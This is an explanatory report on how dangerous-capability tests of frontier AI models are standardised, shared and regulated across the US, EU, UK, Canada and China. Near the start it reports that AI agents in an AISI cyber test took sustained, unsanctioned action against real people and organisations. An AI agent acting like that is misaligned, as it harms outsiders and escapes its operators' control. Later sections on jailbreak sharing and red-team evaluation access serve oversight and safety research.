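The Network's guide is advisory, so testers can ignore it without breaking any rule. A formal standard can have more influence because buyers can require it, auditors can certify companies against it and, in Europe, regulators can rely on it. No formal standard seems to exist yet for testing whether an AI model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The closest documents are voluntary drafts from the US standards agency, NIST.

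### Guidance, standards and the law

Guidance is advice that an organisation publishes on its own authority, so it can write the text quickly and change it at will. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent in training or testing does something its operator did not authorise. Among other things, it advises testers to verify and strengthen containment before they let the agent resume. In 2026 AISI, a testing institute, disclosed such a case, in which agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

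Recognised standards bodies approve voluntary standards by formal vote. At ISO, a national standards body or a committee usually proposes the project. The committee votes on whether to start, and at least four or five of its member countries must offer experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it. National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A further vote may follow before publication. ISO says the process usually takes about three years.

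Each country's national standards body casts one vote. The British Standards Institution casts the UK's vote, so AISI can influence the text only by sending experts or persuading others. The wording also matters more than in guidance. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a company that claims to conform must meet every applicable "shall".

A harmonised European standard also has a legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, checks the result against the law, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show by other means that it meets those requirements.

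If a law requires "adequate" testing and a harmonised standard specifies ten attempts at each task, a developer that allows ten attempts is presumed to meet the requirement. A developer that allows only three would have to persuade the regulator that three were enough.

### The American drafts

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed the US centre to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes this mandate. A standards body could later draw on the centre's guidelines, which are not themselves formal standards.

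The document that deals most directly with dangerous capabilities, NIST AI 800-1, predates that mandate. It covers the risk that people will deliberately misuse a general-purpose model to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists a second public draft, which was open for comment until 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. Under the draft, developers should anticipate how someone might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk before release, and respond to misuse afterwards. Separate appendices apply this advice to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. But each developer decides how much risk is too much, so two developers could follow the draft and still set different thresholds.

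NIST AI 800-2 covers one method, automated benchmarks, whatever the subject of the test. CAISI published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. A final version does not seem to have appeared by early December. The draft groups its practices into three stages: defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI also asked readers which practices were already established and which were only emerging.

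*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton University, argues that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy. For dangerous capabilities, a less reliable model isn't necessarily safer. If two models have the same average score on a set of hacking tasks, an attacker who can retry may prefer the less reliable one, because repeated attempts will solve more of the tasks. A standard that required testers to report only average accuracy would hide this difference.

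CAISI covers the statistics in a companion document, NIST AI 800-3. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions when they estimate how well an AI model performs. This helps with a common mistake. Suppose a model always solves the same 20 of a benchmark's 40 tasks. Its score is 50% on every run, so the result looks exact. But if the 40 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the standard error is

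√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%. A tester who wants to know whether the model exceeds a threshold of 60% on such tasks in general can't tell from this result, however often they repeat the test. CAISI demonstrated its approach on 22 models and three general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, not on tests designed to measure dangerous capabilities.

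The newest draft concerns uplift, which many of the developers' thresholds depend on and which the Network's guide leaves out. NIST opened the draft, NIST SP 2400-801, for comment on 24 November 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Comments close on 22 February 2027, so testers are unlikely to have a final text before spring. A common method for uplift studies would have to specify which tools the comparison group may use, how much training participants receive, and how large an effect the study must be able to detect.

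NIST has also tried to speed up the formal process. In its "zero drafts" project, the agency gathers comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. In July 2025 it published an outline for one of these drafts, on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The outline describes a general standard for many kinds of AI system, with no particular focus on weapons or hacking. Even a finished zero draft would place no obligations on testers until a standards body had adopted it.

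Comments from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suggest what such a standard could contain. *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) recommends borrowing concepts from the science of measurement, such as construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to) and test–retest reliability (whether it gives the same result twice). It also recommends that organisations set rules for when to repeat an evaluation, and that they take account of contaminated and saturated benchmarks. For a biology test, construct validity is probably the hardest of these to establish, because a high score on written questions may be weak evidence of success in a laboratory.

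### The international and European committees

The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, known as SC 42, has published dozens of documents since its first meeting in 2018. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, which describes a management system for AI. To be certified, an organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing risk, but an auditor can grant it without checking the quality of the company's dangerous capability tests, such as its virology questions.

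SC 42 has come closer to test methods in its 42119 series on testing AI. One part, a 2025 technical specification, outlines how to apply established software testing practices to AI systems. The committee has also been working on parts about red-teaming and systems that generate text, which could standardise how testers plan and document an exercise. But these documents are general, so a tester would still need to find the threat model, questions and pass mark for a CBRN or cyber test elsewhere.

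CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the EU's AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission's request of May 2023 covers risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other topics. "Cybersecurity" here means protecting an AI system from attack, not measuring how well the system could attack others, so the request offers little guidance for testing hacking ability.

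The request also concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models too, but the Commission does not appear to have issued a request for them. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but no harmonised standard sets out such protocols for dangerous capabilities. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance in the meantime, but following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

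### Drafting time and the life of a test

The European work has been slow even for ordinary AI systems. The committee missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures, such as letting some drafts skip the last formal vote, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Even on that schedule, the work would have taken about three and a half years.

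Benchmarks can become obsolete in less than the three years a standard usually takes. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023, when the best system its creators tried, based on GPT-4, answered 39% correctly. Two years later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on the benchmark's Diamond subset. If a committee had started writing GPQA into a standard in late 2023, the standard would have come out about a year after the test had lost most of its value for comparing the strongest models.

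Hacking tests have become outdated at a similar rate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the hardest cyber tasks models could complete in 2023 were at apprentice level, which means less than a year of experience. In 2025 they began to complete expert tasks, which typically require more than ten years. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

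AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. If the length doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in the three years that a standard takes, and

2^9 = 512.

A suite whose longest task took a person one hour would then need tasks of about 500 hours, or 13 working weeks, to be as demanding for the new models. On ISO's fastest normal schedule, 18 months, the required task length would still grow roughly 23-fold. The trend may not continue at this rate, and few testers could build 500-hour tasks. But even much slower growth would leave a fixed list of tasks out of date.

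Standards writers could avoid much of the problem by standardising test methods rather than specific tests. A standard could require every report to give the number of attempts, the token budget, the model version and the result of each attempt, without naming any benchmark. That would have been useful in 2023 and would still be useful now. Methods also become outdated, but more slowly. In the Network's exercise of July 2025, doubling the token limit made almost no difference, but in AISI's tests a year later it made a large one. A standard that fixed a budget based on the first result would now lead testers to underestimate new models. A standard that required testers to keep raising the budget until the score stopped improving would still work, though testing would have cost more.

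The tests themselves could go in a separate register that a smaller group updates. ISO already does something like this with country and currency codes, which maintenance agencies revise without a new vote on the whole standard. For dangerous capabilities, a testing institute could keep the register and replace a benchmark once it was saturated or had leaked. But changing a test can also change the verdict on a model, which is a much bigger decision than adding a currency. The arrangement would also be awkward under EU law, because the Commission checks a particular version of a standard before publishing a reference to that version.

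### How testing institutes could contribute

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort argued that the institutes were well placed to help develop standards because they combine technical expertise with a government mandate and can bring companies and researchers together. The paper considers three groups of countries that could cooperate: those that signed the Seoul declaration, those countries and China, and a globally inclusive group. The three groups could work in parallel, with the institutes keeping their efforts consistent.

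Choosing among them means trading speed and technical expertise against broader participation. The Seoul signatories are few, and several have strong institutes, so they could agree quickly on a technically sound text, but countries outside the group would have had no say in it. Adding China would bring in the other leading developer of frontier models but make negotiations harder and participants more cautious about sharing sensitive tests. A global process has the best claim to legitimacy, but it is also the slowest, and many participants would have no experience of testing models for weapons knowledge.

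Since then, the first group has made the most progress. The Network published its points of consensus two weeks after CAISI released the draft of NIST AI 800-2, and by late July 2026 it had finished a guide that builds on the draft. That took less than six months, compared with about three years for an ISO standard. The Network moved quickly partly because it started with one country's text. NIST reports that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and it describes the centre's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. This description gives other countries, China above all, a reason to resist the text if it later reaches ISO, where they can vote on it, even if it is technically sound.

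Britain has since started work on its own practices. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI proposed to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The post followed the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI says it is offering its expertise to an industry-wide effort, not trying to impose requirements on developers. It draws on three years of testing and on work with its American counterpart.

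AISI is acting now because, it argues, AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices and risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. Most test methods in this field developed around the decision to release a model. If a model can already cause harm inside the company building it, a standard for pre-release tests would apply too late, and testers would need agreed points during training at which to measure the model's abilities.

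This approach should be quicker than starting in a formal committee, since developers can adopt a practice as soon as they find it useful, and a committee can later write down what has worked. But the companies that help shape the practices will have a large influence on the eventual standard, and they are unlikely to volunteer for the most expensive tests. A formal vote by national bodies would give others a chance to object, though by then most developers may have built their systems around the early version.

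At least one leading developer wants formal standards too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism to make national and international frontier standards complementary, and for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI also argues that the United States should lead. American institutions have much of the relevant expertise, so US leadership would probably produce a usable text fastest, but the United States would still have only one vote on it under ISO's rules.

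## Sharing hazardous findings without publishing them

Standards writers want testers to describe their methods in full, but a full description of a test for weapons or hacking skills can be dangerous. If an institute publishes its questions and answers about growing a virus so that others can check a score, the material could help someone grow it. Publication could also contaminate the test, and the prompts might expose a developer's trade secrets.

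Testers usually deal with this by telling some people more than others. The people who learn less need some other reason to believe the result. Leading developers have a voluntary scheme for this kind of sharing in biology. The US government has gone much further in cybersecurity by classifying the test itself.

### Three tiers for biology results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is meant to keep reports from giving attackers information they can use. It is also meant to prevent what the FMF calls an attention hazard, in which a report alerts attackers to a possibility they had not considered. The FMF therefore recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe.

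| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, type of test, participants' background, models tested, harmless sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, how testers enhanced the model |
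| 3 | Only those who need the information to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer, the evaluator or a security agency | Specific vulnerabilities, biology training data, private test sets |

A developer that tested a model's ability to troubleshoot virology experiments would publish the type of test, a sample question with the virus's name removed, the model's accuracy, any human baseline, and an overall risk level. Government agencies and other developers could also learn the full threat model. A prompt that reliably extracted dangerous instructions would go only to the people who needed it to fix the problem. The FMF would allow wider sharing of that prompt after the fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

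The second tier includes much of what determines whether two scores are comparable, such as the details of capability elicitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted developers to publish these details, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the first tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. The public can therefore learn that two developers ran the same kind of test, but often can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models.

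Eight of the 18 items in the scheme can also change tier depending on the results. Some experts consulted by the FMF argue that a developer should disclose more when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and there is less to hide. A developer whose model has crossed a threshold might publish little more than the overall risk level.

Withholding the methods behind a hazardous finding is sensible for any single report, but if a developer normally publishes its methods and suddenly stops, attackers can guess that the new model is worth their attention. The developer could avoid this by deciding before the test how much detail it will publish, whatever the result. That level of detail would have to be safe even for the worst result, so the public would learn less about harmless models too.

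### Sharing between member firms

The FMF also provides a channel for information that its members don't want to publish. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards);
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it;
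- "capabilities of concern", such as help with CBRN weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

A firm that discovered a new dangerous ability in its own model could warn its rivals, who could test for it in theirs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all limited to safety and security, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards and detecting misuse. The Forum also set up legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

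Some uses of the channel are publicly known. While preparing the agreement, the FMF arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should respond to biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad ends, and to develop related evaluation datasets. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the FMF to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg.

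Of these examples, the evaluation datasets come closest to a step towards common tests. Most of the others concern attacks on models, and none describes a firm changing a dangerous capability test because of a rival's finding. The Frontier Model Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but doesn't name any. Outsiders therefore know that the channel works, but not whether it has made members' assessments more alike.

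The FMF plans to include other frontier companies in the agreement and is exploring how to share information with governments, which are not part of it. It warns that firms will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That is probably true, but under the current arrangement a finding could reach five competitors before it reached any government.

### The classified US cyber benchmark

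On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA is responsible for signals intelligence and has a large role in cybersecurity. Its director decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

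The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, which would get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

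An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the change because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that only the second step is optional: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Developers may not learn how their models did, because the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

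The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House does not plan to publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

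By late August it was still unclear whether any company had submitted a model through the programme. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, who did not name the companies the agency was talking to. The White House had told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This leaves a gap in coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three other possible causes of gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short.

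The government may also be publishing less about its other tests. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter about reports that CAISI, the US centre, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican, supports the NSA's role but argues that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models. If the reports are right, outsiders lost a public source of test results in the same month that the government began work on a secret test.

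### Comparing a secret threshold with a public one

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is vague in places, but it is public, so another developer can test its own model against the wording and argue about the result.

Nobody outside the process can compare the NSA's threshold with a developer's. Suppose OpenAI rates a model as Critical and the NSA designates it a covered frontier model. The two verdicts seem to agree, but the NSA's threshold might be so low that several much weaker models would also cross it. If the NSA instead decided that the model was not covered, outsiders couldn't tell whether its threshold was higher than OpenAI's, its test measured different skills, or its staff had done less to bring out the model's abilities.

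Outsiders could learn a little about the secret test's threshold if the NSA published its decisions. Suppose models A, B and C solve 30%, 50% and 70% of the tasks in a public hacking test, and the NSA designates only C. If the secret test ranks models the same way, which it may not, its threshold lies between B's ability and C's. But the order doesn't require the NSA to publish its decisions. The estimate would also become useless if the NSA changed its test, and outsiders might not know about the change.

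The two thresholds also serve different purposes. OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards when a model crosses its threshold, while the government invites the developer to provide early access when a model crosses the NSA's. A government might reasonably set a much lower threshold for looking at a model than for restricting it, so even two published thresholds would need careful comparison.

There are good security reasons to keep at least part of the test secret. A realistic hacking test could contain working attacks on software that nobody has fixed yet, and could reveal which techniques the NSA knows about and which systems it worries about most. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency is already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to assess its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean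 and Iranian ones. A test based on such work would be valuable to an adversary. Developers could also train models on published tasks, and a published ranking would show thieves which model to steal. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

These reasons are strongest for the tasks and weaker for a general description of the threshold. They hardly apply to the framework, because rules for protecting a developer's trade secrets or choosing trusted partners needn't reveal anything about hacking. Keeping those rules private also leaves US allies unable to tell whether they could ever see the evidence. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

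Secrecy can also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems become a more attractive target if they hold sensitive details about many models.

### Canada's case for openness by default

Canada's testing institute starts from the opposite presumption, that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. Otherwise, it argues, nobody can trust their results, compare them or base decisions on them. Openness also lets other researchers find mistakes. The institute made this case in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post on the website of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry that leads it.

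At a minimum, the institute wants evaluators to report what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflict of interest. Most of this is safe to publish even when the test covers a dangerous subject. In the institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better. An evaluator can publish that interval without revealing any of the questions.

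Evaluators should withhold datasets with dangerous content, findings that would help someone repeat an attack on a model, and enough of the test questions to keep later models from training on them. When they withhold a dataset, they should still explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps provide artificial examples. The institute also distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and the developer need to know. It counts the other members of the Network among the bodies that could securely receive details of jailbreaks.

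This resembles the FMF's scheme, and both would keep weapons questions and working jailbreaks from the public. The main difference is that the FMF requires a justification for sharing more widely, while Canada's institute requires one for withholding. For example, the FMF keeps elicitation details within trusted networks unless they are clearly safe, while Canada's institute would publish prompts and settings unless they could help an attacker. The Canadian rule would therefore make far more scores comparable, but with a higher risk of releasing something harmful by mistake.

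Officials could describe the NSA's benchmark as selective disclosure too, since it concerns hacking. Under the Canadian rule, the NSA would still have to publish the test's purpose and limitations and an outline of its method. But the rule doesn't specify who decides whether an exception is justified, and an agency that decides this for itself can withhold almost anything.

Such decisions also need regular review. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which covers what the two institutes should tell the Network, Thurnherr (2025) stresses that the factors behind each decision change over time. For instance, a jailbreak becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw, while an old virology question could become more dangerous if new models make it easier to act on the answer.

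### Verdicts and cleared reviewers

The least revealing way to share a secret result is to give only a summary verdict, such as "this model is above our threshold" or "high risk". The recipient can verify who issued the verdict and which model it concerns, but cannot check anything about the test. A verdict is still useful to someone who already trusts the issuer and needs to act quickly.

The issuer could make it more informative by including public models for comparison. For example, a government could rank five named public models by their performance on its secret test and state that a new model did better than four of them and worse than the fifth. Recipients could then run their own tests on the five public models. If the two rankings matched, it would probably not be by luck, since five models can be ranked in 120 ways. The match would still be only weak evidence that the secret test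 measures hacking well, because stronger models tend to do better on almost any difficult test.

Another option is to let a few reviewers with security clearance see everything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes this for the NSA's benchmark. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These non-governmental organisations do long-term research for the government. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make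 the final decision.

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Companies could then check whether they qualify, and outsiders could check whether the government had applied the criteria fairly. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so this is probably the easier of the two proposals to adopt.

Cleared assessors could inspect the tasks, look for scoring errors and check that the NSA treats all developers alike. The public could verify only who the assessors were, who paid them and what they had access to. The assessors would also not be fully independent. Their centres rely on government sponsors, and for several that sponsor is the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. If one of those centres reported a serious fault, it would be criticising its own sponsor. A rule that let assessors publish their disagreement in general terms would give outsiders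 more reason to trust their approval. Foreign governments would gain little unless their own experts could also get clearance.

### Private tests and controlled access to models

A trusted party can also keep the questions secret and test every model on them itself. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada considers this a suitable role for impartial bodies such as the Network's members. Recipients can compare the models' scores because one tester used the same questions and settings for all of them. But because they don't see the questions, they can't verify that the questions are good or that the answer key is correct.

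If the tester publishes part of the question set, recipients can also check for contamination. Suppose the tester randomly divides 200 questions into two halves and publishes one. A later model scores 85% on the public half and 60% on the private half. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the model was probably trained on the public questions, and the 60% is the better estimate of its ability. Nobody has settled how large the private share should be, but the Canadian institute notes that it has to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

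The tester can also prove later that it didn't change the questions. Before the first test, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of questions. Nobody can reconstruct the questions from a well-made hash, but a reviewer who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one.

When the secret is the model and not the test, developers can offer structured access, which lets outside evaluators study a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to the model:

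| Access | What the evaluator can use | What this helps to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning | That the model has an ability; the reasoning can help show whether a failure was a refusal |
| Grey-box | Limited internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, with less random variation in the scores |
| White-box | All internal data, and the ability to train the model further | Whether further training or a closer look reveals abilities that prompting missed |

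Evaluators also need information and time. They can't properly check a developer's claims without knowing how it ran its own tests. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The 30 days available under the US framework would give evaluators much more time, if developers granted all of them.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues recommend protections that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, and supervised rooms for reading sensitive documents. These seem adequate for most purposes, but developers need staff to run them.

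Structured access lets the evaluator verify the developer's claims, but everyone else still has to trust the evaluator's report. When both the evaluator and the developer have secrets, one also has to trust the other. If an institute sends private weapons questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them, and if the developer hands over the model instead, it has to trust the institute's security.

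A possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its operator can't look into. The institute would load its questions, the developer would load its model, and the enclave would release only the score and proof of which files the computer had used. Both sides could verify that this test on this model produced this score, without seeing each other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. The institute would also find it harder to debug its test, because it couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model had failed a question or the software had cut off its answer.

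## One model under EU, US, UK and Chinese rules

A developer can choose which trusted parties see its sensitive results, unless a law gives an authority the right to see those results. A model released worldwide is subject to several such laws.

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of €20 billion trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 computing operations, and the model is more capable than any the company has released. On 15 December 2026, the company launches it as a public chatbot in the EU, the US, the UK and mainland China. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The Chinese launch is the least realistic assumption, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots there, but it allows a comparison with Chinese rules.

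| Rules | What the developer must test | Who tests | When | Who gets the results | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and other systemic risks it identifies | The developer, and usually an outside evaluator; the Commission may also test | During development, and in full before release | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | No release until the risk is acceptable; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
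| California: SB 53 | Whatever its own published framework promises | The developer; outsiders are optional | By release | The public, in summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same as in California | From 1 January 2027 | The public, in summary | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| US: White House Accord | No specific test so far | Internal teams and outside auditors | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | The company's board, at least | No legal penalty |
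| UK | Nothing | AISI, if the developer agrees | By agreement | The developer and the government | No legal penalty |
| China | Harmful or unlawful content, and refusals | The developer or a firm it hires; regulators may test again | Before public launch | The internet regulator | No lawful public launch; suspension or blocking |

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this one took 30 times as many. Article 55 therefore requires the company to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure.

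The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into steps. A signatory must have its safety framework approved internally at least two weeks before release, which here means by 1 December. For each of the four risks the Code specifies, the signatory then describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

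The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report covers how the company ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and why it considers the risks acceptable. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report on 15 December and the full one up to 15 business days later.

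Signatories may go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. But they write the criteria themselves, and the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

### What Appendix 3 requires of a test

Appendix 3 of the Code comes closest to a legal definition of a good dangerous capability test. Samwald and colleagues list three properties that every evaluation in the full assessment must have:

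- Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test itself. A fault that cuts off the model's answers before they are complete would undermine it.
- External validity means that the result tells the tester something about the world outside the test. A multiple-choice biology score lacks it if people who get such answers still fail in the laboratory.
- Reproducibility means that others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

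The company can show that even a secret test is reproducible in this sense by having an independent party repeat the work, or by giving the AI Office the data, code and settings through a secure channel. Both options suit virology questions that nobody should publish.

The appendix also says that testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their risk scenarios, and the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. The risk scenario therefore helps testers choose between one attempt and ten, but the appendix gives no number. Two developers with different scenarios could still report very different success rates for the same model, though the AI Office could at least see why from their reports.

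Testers must also attack the safeguards, and do so more thoroughly the more the company relies on them. The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the danger being tested. A PhD or three years of work in a relevant field would be evidence of this.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory can do without them only if its model is comparably safe to an earlier one or if the signatory can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception is unlikely to apply to a company's most capable model. The company picks the evaluator but must explain its choice to the AI Office. After release, it must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30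 business days.

Appendix 3 is much more demanding than anything in the other three jurisdictions. Its main weakness is that it relies on the phrase "state of the art", and someone has to decide whether a given test qualifies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluations can take place before release. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to test every model, so the company doesn't have to wait for an official result before launching.

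For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with revenue below €500 million.

The AI Office started with formal requests for information, sent on 24 August and described by Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. As of early December, it does not seem to have announced a fine over a dangerous capability assessment.

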